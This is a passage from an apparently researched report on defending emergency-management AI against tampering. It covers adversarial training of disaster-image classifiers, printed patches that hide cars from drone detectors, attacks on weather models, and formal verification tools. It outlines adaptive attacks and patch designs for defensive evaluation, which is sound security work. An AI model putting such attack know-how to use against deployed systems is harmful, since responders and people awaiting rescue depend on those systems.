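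Accuracy in a single test on 400 images must be a multiple of 0.25%, but five of the 45 reported figures don't fit, even allowing for rounding to one decimal place. An accuracy of 83.4%, for example, would mean 333.6 correct images. These figures could be averages over several runs, but Kose and Zhou don't mention any. They also report 30 trained models, although their settings give 45, and they don't say which model their one clean accuracy figure belongs to. Anyone relying on the exact figures would need the raw results.

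The undefended model's scores suggest another problem: the attack was probably too weak. A white-box attacker knows the right answer and pushes the model away from it, so accuracy can fall to zero, yet the scores stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. A total movement of 0.010 was enough to bring accuracy down to 31%, but a budget six times as large brought it only to the low twenties. At the 4/255 budget with the largest steps, which allowed about 50% more movement than 0.010, accuracy was still 31.25%. Something was probably holding the attack back, such as a fault in the code or a search that got stuck. If so, the same weak attack would also make the defended models look more robust than they are.

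*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles figures for 186 image models with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten classes of tiny photographs, the most robust model keeps 75.28% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The disaster classifier apparently did as well at twice that budget, after training on 3,200 photographs. It had only four classes to tell apart, which is easier, but its larger photographs also give an attacker more pixels to change. The experiment is reasonable evidence that adversarial training helps against this kind of PGD attack, but poor evidence for the 75% figure.

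### Attacks designed for the defense

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) treats the result of an attack test as an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may always exist. Formal proofs supply a lower bound. How close the upper bound is to the model's true robustness depends on how hard the tester tried to find a successful attack.

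A serious test uses an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defense, because some defenses only make the gradient less useful to an attacker. For instance, a model's outputs may be so flat or jagged that PGD misses harmful changes close to the original image. An adaptive attacker can replace the troublesome part of the model with a smooth approximation or search without gradients.

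Kose and Zhou tested their defense only with PGD, within the range of budgets used in training, and left other attacks to future work. Two quick checks would have helped show whether PGD was working properly. The first is to keep raising the budget. At *ε* = 0.5 an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform gray, so if accuracy on the four equally common classes stays above 25%, the attack is faulty. The second is to test the defended model on altered images made using a different model. If these lower accuracy more than the white-box attack does, the defended model's gradients are misleading.

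Many researchers now test robustness on ordinary photographs with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report AutoAttack results for four leading robust models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and each score is based on 1,000 images.

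| Model | Clean accuracy | Under 100 steps of PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Scores under AutoAttack were 1.6 to 4.3 points lower than under PGD. The gap is small because developers have tested these models hard for years, and a newer, less-tested defense could lose far more. Even the best of these models fails on more than a third of images under attack. It is also more than four times as large as ResNet-101, a drawback on a drone with limited computing power.

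### Larger changes and printed patches

A model trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail at 20/255. A colored pattern printed and laid on a roof changes only a small part of the photograph, but it can turn those pixels from black to white, a change of 255 levels. The largest change allowed in the disaster experiment was 16 levels.

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied printed patches that hide cars from aerial cameras. They used 843 frames from a camera above a side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing, and measured a detector's average confidence in the cars actually present. A detector normally reports an object when its confidence is above 0.50. After ordinary training on the site's own images, the average was 0.96. A patch prepared on the original public model reduced this to 0.36, and one prepared with knowledge of the newly trained model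 reduced it to 0.14.

The team also tried adversarial training but found it "highly unstable," with poor results in every setting, though they give no figures. Their own defense, ARMOR, teaches the detector to recognize partly covered cars without searching for a worst case. It blacks out everything outside the labeled boxes around the cars and pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars. The last phase of training mixes the original images back in, because a detector that has seen only cars on black backgrounds starts detecting cars where there are none.

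With ARMOR, the detector's average confidence was 0.92 on clean images, 0.73 against the patch from the public model and 0.62 against an adaptive attack, which used a patch designed for the defended detector. Wang, Lau and colleagues then tried five variations of the adaptive attack. The most successful one started the search from a random pattern and lowered average confidence to 0.48, just below the detection threshold. ARMOR still did much better than the other defenses, which scored between 0.14 and 0.30 against the original adaptive attack.

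Physical tests gave similar results. With printed patches on real car roofs, average confidence was 0.38 after ordinary training and 0.75 with ARMOR. But on motion-blurred images without any patch, confidence was 0.95 after ordinary training and 0.65 with ARMOR. Drones often take blurred pictures, so an agency that expects no attackers might reasonably prefer the ordinary detector. The test frames also come from the same camera as the training frames, which makes the task easier than working in a new town after an earthquake. ARMOR also helped in a second test, on drone images of a parking lot, so the benefit isn't confined to one street.

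Reznik and colleagues looked at changes much larger than any budget. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures that each made two robust models give confident but conflicting answers, then asked 60 people to choose between those answers. The four models used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but the average has to be 50% because exactly one of the two competing models can agree with a given person on each picture. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so resisting small changes evidently doesn't make a model classify pictures the way people do.

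### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on normal images, because it makes the model stop using features that are useful but easy to tamper with. Research papers tend to understate this loss by reporting a robust model's clean accuracy without the accuracy the same network would have reached with ordinary training. Bunzel compared the two and found that 30 robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design. Among models with exactly matching designs, the average loss was about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 points on CIFAR-100. The ordinary ImageNet models were trained with older methods, so the true loss today may be larger.

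The disaster classifier's loss of 2.25 points is therefore unusually small. Having only four classes probably helps, since there are fewer similar categories to confuse. But the results for each class show a shift between the kinds of error that the average hides.

| Clean test photographs (100 of each) | Wrong before adversarial training | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 2 | 9 |
| Wildfire | 2 | 8 |
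| Earthquake damage | 4 | 6 |
| Normal scene | 19 | 13 |

After adversarial training, the model was better at recognizing normal scenes and worse at recognizing disasters. Some of the new errors confuse one disaster with another, which may matter little if someone will check the picture anyway. The serious errors are disasters labeled as normal. Kose and Zhou don't count these directly, but their precision figures (the share of images labeled "normal" that really were) imply a rise from 2 to 9 out of 300, while false alarms fell by six. When no one is attacking the model, this change is a net loss for a service that is harmed much more by a missed flood than by a false alarm. These are small counts from a single report, and another training run might give a different balance. An agency could also adjust the threshold for calling a scene normal.

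Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. In the setting where the undefended model scored 21%, the adversarially trained one scored 76.2%. If a fraction *q* of all images were under attack, adversarial training would gain 55.2 × *q* points of overall accuracy from the attacked images and lose 2.25 × (1 − *q*) points from the rest. The gain and loss are equal when *q* is about 4%, and below that the undefended model gets more images right. No published case shows an attack on even one image in a real disaster, so by this calculation the undefended model is the better choice for most agencies. But the calculation treats all images as equally important, and an attacker would choose the ones that matter most.

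### Cleaning the image or asking several models

Another defense, input purification, leaves the classifier as it is and tries to remove the attacker's changes from an image before classification. In a common version, software adds random noise to drown out the changes, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained on clean images. Kose and Zhou describe one such system, developed by Yu, Xu and Ghamisi for satellite and aerial images, that adapts to unknown alterations across several datasets.

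An agency can use a diffusion model to remove tampering from images before they reach a classifier it has bought and cannot retrain. But this adds processing time for every image, which adversarial training does not, and it may remove a faint plume of smoke along with the tampering. It also doesn't necessarily stop an attacker who adapts to the defense. The attack on GenCast succeeded using an approximate gradient through a similar chain of noise-removing steps.

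Simpler cleaning did poorly against the printed patches. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested image compression and a method that finds and masks suspicious areas. Against the patch from the public model, cleaning raised average confidence from 0.36 to 0.48 at best. Compression removes fine, grainy patterns, but the attackers had made their patch smooth so that a distant camera could see it. The patch in the harder test was designed only for the detector, so an attacker who also took the cleaning into account might have done more damage.

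An ensemble combines the answers of several models, so an attacker has to fool most of them at once. According to Kose and Zhou, Lu and colleagues built one for drone images, trained each model with a different form of adversarial training, and added a filter that rejects suspicious images before classification. Five models need about five times the computing of one. An ensemble also helps only if its models have different weaknesses, and they may not. For example, the patch from the public car detector also worked on retrained versions of it and, less well, on a newer and much smaller detector.

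Rejecting an image is safer than misclassifying it only if a person then checks the image. If a filter wrongly rejects 5% of clean images, a survey of 10,000 photographs leaves 500 for people to check by hand. An attacker could also delay the survey by triggering rejections. A small drone can't easily run a diffusion model to clean images, or an ensemble of five networks, in flight, but it could send its images to a computer on the ground if the radio link holds. Adversarial training is the most practical of the three methods aboard the drone, while cleaning or an ensemble makes more sense at a command post. None of the three fully solves the problem, and *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) lists reliable performance under attack as an open challenge.

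### Why weather models are a harder case

The min-max objective assumes that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. A photograph of a flood, for example, still shows a flood after every pixel has changed slightly. This assumption can fail in weather forecasting because the atmosphere is chaotic, so a small change in the starting conditions can change the outcome. If developers altered those conditions but kept the original outcome as the correct answer, they would teach the model to ignore differences that affect the weather.

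In *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting*, one of a series of white papers written for ECMWF, Schmidt, Akila and colleagues (2026) conclude that robustness is desirable only as long as the model can still capture unstable weather. In a paper on attacks from the same series, *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) advise training on altered inputs only where a model overreacts to a change that should have had little effect. Like Imgrund and colleagues, they expect this training to require a lot of computing and possibly make forecasts worse.

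It is hard to tell which reactions are overreactions. A physics-based simulation could supply the right answer for each altered input, but it is slow and would have to run many thousands of times, because the inputs keep changing as the model learns. A faster version might simulate only a few hundred of the most damaging alterations and train on those. That would be a sensible experiment, though any errors in the simulation would carry over into the training data.

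No one appears to have published a global weather model with adversarial training. The closest case is a model that predicts Germany's total wind power from maps of forecast wind speed. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) reports that PGD attacks could easily steer this model toward a false forecast and that adversarial training made it much more robust, although attacks on some individual samples still succeeded. Adversarial training suits this problem better than weather forecasting because the wind maps cover the same hours as the power output, so a small error in wind speed has no time to grow.

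Mahendran and colleagues see some promise in ensembles as a defense. Weather services already run many forecasts from slightly different starting points, and an attacker trying to hide a storm would have to keep it out of most of them. If the attack only partly succeeded, the forecasts would disagree more than usual, which would be a warning. The argument is strongest for an ensemble of different models. GenCast produces varied forecasts from one set of weights, and attackers overcame that variation.

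### Retraining during an emergency

If someone is tampering with drone images during a flood and the agency's classifier has had only ordinary training, computing time probably wouldn't prevent the agency from retraining it adversarially. Kose and Zhou used one high-end graphics processor and don't report how long training took, but their settings imply 64,000 image passes for ordinary training (3,200 images, 20 times each). Adversarial training with 10 attack steps would need about 384,000 passes, which would take roughly 20 minutes at 300 passes a second, a cautious guess for such a processor. With 30 steps, it would take about an hour.

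Labeling is a bigger problem, because the classifier needs correctly labeled photographs, preferably of the current flood in the same landscape, and the people who could label them are busy. Using old photographs avoids the wait, but the distribution shift remains. Wang, Lau and colleagues had 780 labeled images from the right site and still could not get adversarial training to work, possibly because locating objects is harder to learn than classifying whole photographs. Their random patches use the labels a detector already needs and require no search for a worst case, so they might be easier to apply quickly. Neither team tried retraining during an emergency.

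The agency would also have to test the new model before trusting it. An accuracy of 75% measured on 400 images has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and reliably estimating how many floods the model misses requires many flood images it has not seen. Skipping these tests would be dangerous because adversarial training may have made the disaster classifier miss more disasters on clean images. If the attacker can add tampered images to the new training photographs, they could also poison the model, whereas previously their tampering affected only one image at a time.

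Adversarial training is better done before the season starts, so that the agency has both versions ready, the ordinary model for normal use and the robust one for when it suspects tampering. An agency that classifies whole photographs can start from a published robust ImageNet model, which saves most of the computing. However, attackers can download and study the same model. For detectors that locate objects, Wang, Lau and colleagues warn that a robust starting model may not be available. Until the agency has a tested replacement, the quickest response to suspected tampering is to have people recheck the images, starting with those the software marked as normal.

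## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

Formal verification tries to prove that a model is safe for a whole set of inputs at once, which attack tests can't do. Engineers have long proved properties of control software, whose rules are written by people. Neural networks are harder to verify because their behavior comes from thousands or billions of learned numbers that mean little individually.

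### A flood alarm, step by step

A verification problem consists of a network *f*, a set *X* of possible inputs, and a property that the output should have. The task is to prove that *f*(*x*) has the property for every *x* in *X*, or to find a counterexample, an input in *X* for which the property fails. If a tool runs out of time, the answer remains unknown.

Suppose a flood alarm takes two readings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and sounds if *y* is positive, where

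*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At *x*₁ = 1.0 and *x*₂ = 0.5, *y* is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so the alarm sounds. Would it still sound if each reading could be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction?

Bound propagation carries ranges instead of single numbers through the network. Here *x*₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. Their sum is therefore between 1.1 and 1.9, and their difference between 0.1 and 0.9. ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged, so *y* is at least 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. This proves that the alarm sounds for every combination of readings in these ranges.

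With errors of up to 0.3, the sum is at least 0.9 and the difference at most 1.1, which gives only *y* ≥ −0.2. This doesn't mean that the alarm can fail, because the bound combines the lowest sum, which needs a low *x*₁, with the highest difference, which needs a high *x*₁, and these can't occur together.

Branch and bound avoids this problem by splitting the input range into cases and bounding each one. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is zero or more, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so *y* = 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.4. If *x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero, so *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is at least 0.9. The alarm sounds in both cases, which completes the proof.

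Every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 20 of them could produce about a million cases. Modern tools use tighter bounds to avoid splitting. One method, CROWN, replaces each such ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which preserves the link between the output and the original readings. In the example, it gives *y* ≥ 0.35 without any split.

The alarm works for any error below 0.5, the point at which *x*₂, and therefore *y*, could be zero. Simple ranges can prove this only for errors below 0.25. Anything proved with this method is true, but the method can miss some true statements.

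The same method can show whether the alarm would still sound if some data were missing. Suppose the first gauge fails and *x*₁ could be anything from 0 to 2, while *x*₂ is still accurate to within 0.2. Splitting the problem again shows that *y* is at least 0.3, so the alarm still sounds. If the second gauge fails instead, *x*₂ could be zero and the alarm could stay silent. An agency could learn this before the flood season and install a spare for the second gauge. The proof also holds if an attacker controls only the first gauge, as long as the false readings stay between 0 and 2.

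### What current tools can solve

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the latest one, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Eight teams took part the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

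The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, called benchmarks. Whoever proposed a benchmark chose the time limit for each problem, for example 20 seconds for small text classifiers and 100 seconds for one group of image classifiers. The rules capped the total of these limits at six hours per benchmark. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing if it ran out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

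The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows the winner's results on seven of the benchmarks.

| What the networks do | Learned numbers (parameters) | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
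|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Screen questions to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Classify small photographs (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Recognize road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify small photographs (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
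| Classify full-size photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Smaller networks are not always easier to verify. Verifiers solved every problem for VGG16, the largest network in the competition, although some of those problems alter only a single pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of their problems, which allow every pixel to change by one brightness level, remained unsolved. Transformers multiply varying quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU.

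The 94% doesn't measure how likely a tool is to solve an agency's own problem. The chatbot benchmark supplies almost a third of the problems, and without it the winner's share falls to 91%. The winning team had also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and every team could tune its tool. On the other hand, the organizers of several benchmarks had removed the easiest problems. SuperSimple, a basic tool meant to show what non-experts can achieve, solved 46%, which may be a better guide for an agency without a verification specialist.

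A slow proof is acceptable if developers have months to complete it before the flood season. But a proof applies only to one exact set of weights, so an agency that retrains its model during an emergency has to repeat the proof within minutes or hours.

### Mistakes in the proofs

The reliability of a proof depends on the software that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool accounted for 955 of the 1,135 such cases, mostly because of a late programming error. The winning tool had one such case, in a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. These totals combine invalid counterexamples, which waste engineers' time, with false proofs, which are more serious because they could put an unsafe model into use.

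False proofs are also harder to detect. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems in the table, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks, although the winner reported only 123. ACT may really have proved more, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output each proof in a form that separate software can check.

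Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verification methods treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round almost every result. The order of addition can therefore change the answer. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). As a result, the same network can give slightly different outputs on different processors.

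In earlier competitions, the organizers tolerated small violations of a problem's limits, so they could in principle accept both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem. In 2026 they required the counterexample's input to satisfy the limits exactly and allowed a discrepancy of up to 0.0001 only in the output. A counterexample that needed this allowance could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the program that checks the counterexamples also rounds its results.

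For the flood alarm, a proof that *y* is at least 0.35 leaves plenty of room for rounding, but a proof that *y* is at least 0.000001 may not. A careful agency would require a margin and check that it exceeds the rounding error on the actual device. The competing tool PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not when it runs on a faster graphics processor.

### Randomized smoothing

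A different method, randomized smoothing, can be used on a network of any size because it requires no analysis of the network's internal structure. The software makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each one, classifies them all and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that no change to the photograph smaller than the following radius can alter this result:

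*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the probability of the most common label and *p*B is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With *σ* = 0.25, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, *R* is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The result holds because the noisy copies of the original and of a slightly altered photograph overlap heavily. If an attacker changes the photograph by *d*, the probability of the winning label can fall from 0.9 to no less than Φ(1.28 − *d*/*σ*). This bound is about 0.68 at *d* = 0.2 and 0.5 at *d* = 0.32, where another label could win. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the network.

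The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image. A 224 × 224 color photograph has 150,528 values, so a change of size 0.32 spread evenly alters each value by only 0.32/√150,528 ≈ 0.0008, or about a fifth of one gray level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker could instead change a single value by about 82 levels.

Larger radii are possible, but they greatly reduce accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet. The "Correct and certified" column below shows how often the classifier was both correct and provably stable within the radius.

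| Radius | Same radius spread evenly, in gray levels | Correct and certified | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 12% | 44% |

The smallest budget in the disaster-image experiment allowed every value to change by four gray levels, which is twice the largest radius in this table. The certificates therefore guarantee robustness only against attacks much weaker than those the adversarially trained disaster models faced.

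The certificate is also statistical, because nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network and the software has to estimate it from a sample. A small sample gives a small radius. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident only that *p*A is above about 93%, which gives a radius of 0.38 at *σ* = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is about 0.95.

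*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the typical number of model runs per input at tens or hundreds of thousands. At 1,000 runs a second, a survey of 10,000 photographs would take 28 hours with 10,000 runs per photograph. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a shortcut that cuts one setup from 2,000 runs per image to 51. At 51 runs per photograph, the same survey would take under nine minutes. But the shortcut's guarantee is "marginal," meaning it limits the error rate over many images and not for each image separately. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

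*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because it wrongly certifies some images, usually fewer than 0.1%. That seems too strict for damage surveys, where ordinary misclassification is far more common. The paper proposes instead to limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. In the flood example, *y* can change by at most twice the size of the change in the readings. Since *y* starts at 1.0, any change in the readings smaller than 0.5 leaves the alarm on, and no sampling is needed to prove this. Calculating a useful limit for an existing large network is difficult, so developers have to design the network around the limit. *LipNeXt* extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters.

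### What can be specified

Every proof requires a property stated mathematically, which is easiest to write when the network's inputs have a clear physical meaning. For instance, the aerospace company Collins gave the competition networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. It specified that small sensor errors should change the prediction only slightly, that the prediction should move in the right direction as certain readings rise, and that readings in given ranges should lead to predictions in a given range. A flood agency could write similar rules, such as requiring an alarm whenever the river is above four meters and heavy rain is forecast.

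A neural network may not satisfy a rule, even a sensible one. One set of 50 problems tested whether aircraft collision-avoidance networks respond consistently as their inputs rise or fall, and four of the tools found a counterexample for every problem. These counterexamples are useful because developers can then correct the network or add a rule that overrides it.

Proving correctness is much harder for networks that classify photographs, because nobody knows how to define an unsafe building in terms of pixel brightness. This is also why developers train these networks on examples. Developers can easily express as a formula the requirement that small pixel changes do not alter the label, so they prove this stability instead of correctness. However, a useless model that labels every building "intact" would pass every stability test.

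The pixel changes in these proofs also differ from the disturbances responders usually meet. Dust, fog, low sun or a new camera angle can greatly change most of an image. One competition benchmark covers camera movement in indoor robotics, but the movements are around a hundredth of a millimeter, and a drone hovering in wind moves thousands of times farther. In another benchmark, a second network generates distorted images of handwritten digits, and the proof covers the images it can generate within set limits. Developers could try this method with dust or smoke, but they would have to show separately that the generated images resemble real ones.

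Verification of text classifiers has a similar gap. In the chatbot benchmark, a language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the tiny classifier that takes those numbers as input. They check a region around several rewordings of a sentence. Some points in the region, including some of the 662 counterexamples, may not correspond to any sentence. A proof for the region also doesn't guarantee that a new rewording will fall inside it, so a verified classifier of emergency messages could still miss an unusually worded plea for help.

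### Emergency, weather and language models

None of the networks in the competition comes from emergency management, and nobody appears to have published a proof of this kind for a model that an emergency agency uses. A network that turns a few gauge readings into an alarm could be as small as the aircraft networks, for which the best three tools solved every problem. For such a network, the remaining work is mostly agreeing on the properties to prove and obtaining the model's weights from the vendor.

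The closest result for hazard forecasting concerns a global weather model with 572.5 million parameters. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) proved that the temperature in one of its six-hour forecasts never exceeded 47.240 °C anywhere in a rectangle covering California, including between the model's grid points. The highest temperature they found by sampling the forecast was 47.194 °C, so the bound is at most 0.046 °C above the forecast's true maximum.

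This proof covers a single, fixed input and gives no protection against altered observations like those in the GenCast attack. It concerns the model's prediction, not the actual weather. The input was a smooth approximation of the gridded weather data, and the proof doesn't yet account for rounding. The proof took 3.64 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which would leave less than two and a half hours to act on a live six-hour forecast. The resulting figure was only 0.05 °C above the one from sampling.

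Hsiang and colleagues did not attempt to prove that the weather model resists input errors, because their bounds loosen exponentially with the number of layers. If each layer made the bound five times too wide, eight layers would make it almost 400,000 times too wide. On much smaller models with one or two main layers, their best bounds were 1.4 to 7.5 times as wide as the variation they found by sampling. For longer forecasts, even a perfect bound would have to widen, because weather is chaotic and small differences grow.

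Their method can be more useful for checking whether a prediction obeys a known physical equation. They ran a small model of a chaotic system forward for 25 steps and bounded how much each prediction violated the equation. The violation stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to around 100,000 by the eleventh, although the predicted values still looked moderate. An automatic check could warn forecasters to stop trusting a run. However, it requires a complete equation, which Hsiang and colleagues say data-driven global weather forecasting lacks.

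Language models are harder to verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-2, a 2019 model, on short inputs. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters, whereas many current language models have hundreds of billions. They let the numbers that represent each word change by only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the check doesn't cover replacing even one word, let alone adding a hidden instruction to a message.

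The bounds for several layers also depend on a sampled estimate that Zhang and colleagues multiply by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but this is weaker than a proof. For a version with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes. The method certified 41% of cases for that version, while an attack search failed to break 91%. Some of the cases that were neither certified nor broken may be safe but too hard to prove, and others may have counterexamples that the search missed.

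## Proofs and run-time checks for emergency robots

The learned parts of a rescue robot are usually too large or too hard to specify for engineers to prove anything useful about them. But much of the robot's other software consists of rules about when to move, stop or go home, and engineers can often prove that these rules work whatever the learned parts do. For example, a drone's fire detector may be wrong, but a separate program can order the drone home when the battery is low. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers and found only 31 that applied formal methods to a learned component. The most common method by far was model checking, which 130 of the papers used.

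### Model checking, one property at a time

In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for violations of a stated property. A state is a snapshot, such as "patrolling at full speed with 60% battery." If the checker finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it. Model checking covers rare sequences that a simulation might never hit, such as an operator's command arriving just after an alarm. But the number of states multiplies quickly, as the number of cases does when a neural-network proof is split, so engineers have to simplify the model.

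Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, applied the method to a small wheeled robot that would measure radiation at four points in a nuclear store. Their design has three controllers. The navigator chooses the route and classifies radiation readings as green, amber or red. The ground pilot drives the motors. A safety wrapper between them passes on or blocks commands and has three modes. In patrol mode the robot moves at full speed, in caution mode it slows down, and in emergency mode it stops until someone retrieves it. The wrapper ignores the operator's movement commands in caution and emergency modes.

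One property requires the wrapper to respond to a green radiation reading with speed 2, amber with speed 1 and red with speed 0. The checker starts from the wrapper's initial state and tries all three readings. After a red reading, it lists every event the wrapper could produce next, and the property fails if any of them is not "speed 0." Otherwise the checker continues from each new state until it finds no new ones. The wrapper's model has only 209 states, so a complete search is easy.

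This check detects only wrong events, so a wrapper that froze after a red reading and sent nothing would pass. The team ruled that out by separately proving that the wrapper never gets stuck. Together, the two results show that the stop command comes next, but not how soon, because the property does not include time. To prove that the command comes within half a second, engineers would add a clock to the model and have the checker search for any path on which the deadline passes first. This robot only halts, which could leave it in the most radioactive part of the building. Requiring it to retreat as well would take a second deadline and a model of the way back.

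The other properties cover the order of the waypoints, blocked commands, low battery and staying in emergency mode. Engineers have to check that such rules are compatible. Read literally, the speed rule requires full speed after any green reading, even if the robot has already halted in emergency mode. This rule and the one about staying in emergency mode can both hold only if the wrapper accepts no more readings after the robot halts.

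### Errors in the model and the formula

A second model of the nuclear robot adds probabilities. On each move, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone. If it avoids that, it has a 2% chance of meeting critical radiation at the next stop. Both values are assumed, not measured. To complete the patrol, the robot must make four moves without entering a forbidden zone and find no critical radiation at the first three stops. The probability of this is 0.99⁴ × 0.98³, or about 90%.

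The model printed in the paper would give about 93%. In its code, the navigator and the wrapper act separately, and the checking tool picks at random which goes first. After a critical radiation reading, the robot is therefore as likely to drive on as to halt. The patrol looks more successful because the robot sometimes drives on when the radiation should have stopped it.

One of the printed formulas has a different problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode, but it requires every mission to eventually meet critical radiation and be in emergency mode at that point. Fewer than 8% of missions would meet critical radiation, so even a perfect wrapper would fail the check. Both errors are easy to correct, but a model checker can't detect them because it only checks whether the model satisfies the formula. Someone who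 knows the robot has to compare the model and the formula with the intended behavior.

The results go into an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim such as "the robot is acceptably safe" to smaller claims and finally to evidence. Whenever an engineer saves the file of probability formulas, the team's software reruns the checks and rebuilds that part of the argument, with one claim per formula and the result attached. Engineers link the results from the first model by hand. The automation prevents copying errors, but it would also copy a mistaken formula into the safety argument. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, reduce this risk with templates that turn requirements in restricted English into formulas.

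### The fire-fighting drone

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), reviews a drone that searches for a fire on a building's wall, flies close and sprays it. *Trustworthy ROS Software Architecture for Autonomous Drones Missions*, by Shaukat, Dubey and colleagues (2024), describes the drone's software in detail. The team divided the software into blocks for flight planning, fire detection, aiming the spray, visual navigation, monitoring the battery and water, and communicating with the flight controller. State-machine models describe how the blocks should behave. The team then split the larger blocks into smaller programs, partly so that a hardware fault in one would be less likely to spread.

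*Autonomous Fire-Fighting UAV* (Araujo, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers generated tests by searching a digital model of the drone. Search-based testing typically scores scenarios by how close they come to causing a failure, then varies the most demanding ones. The developers also used conformance testing, which compares the drone's observed behavior with the behavior the model allows. They do not report how many tests they ran or how many failed.

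Shaukat and colleagues also ran a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which the drone's real electronics fly a simulated mission. They logged the drone's position, orientation and commands and compared its path with the planned waypoints. They report that the drone followed the path precisely but give no error in meters. The test did not measure whether the drone could find a fire.

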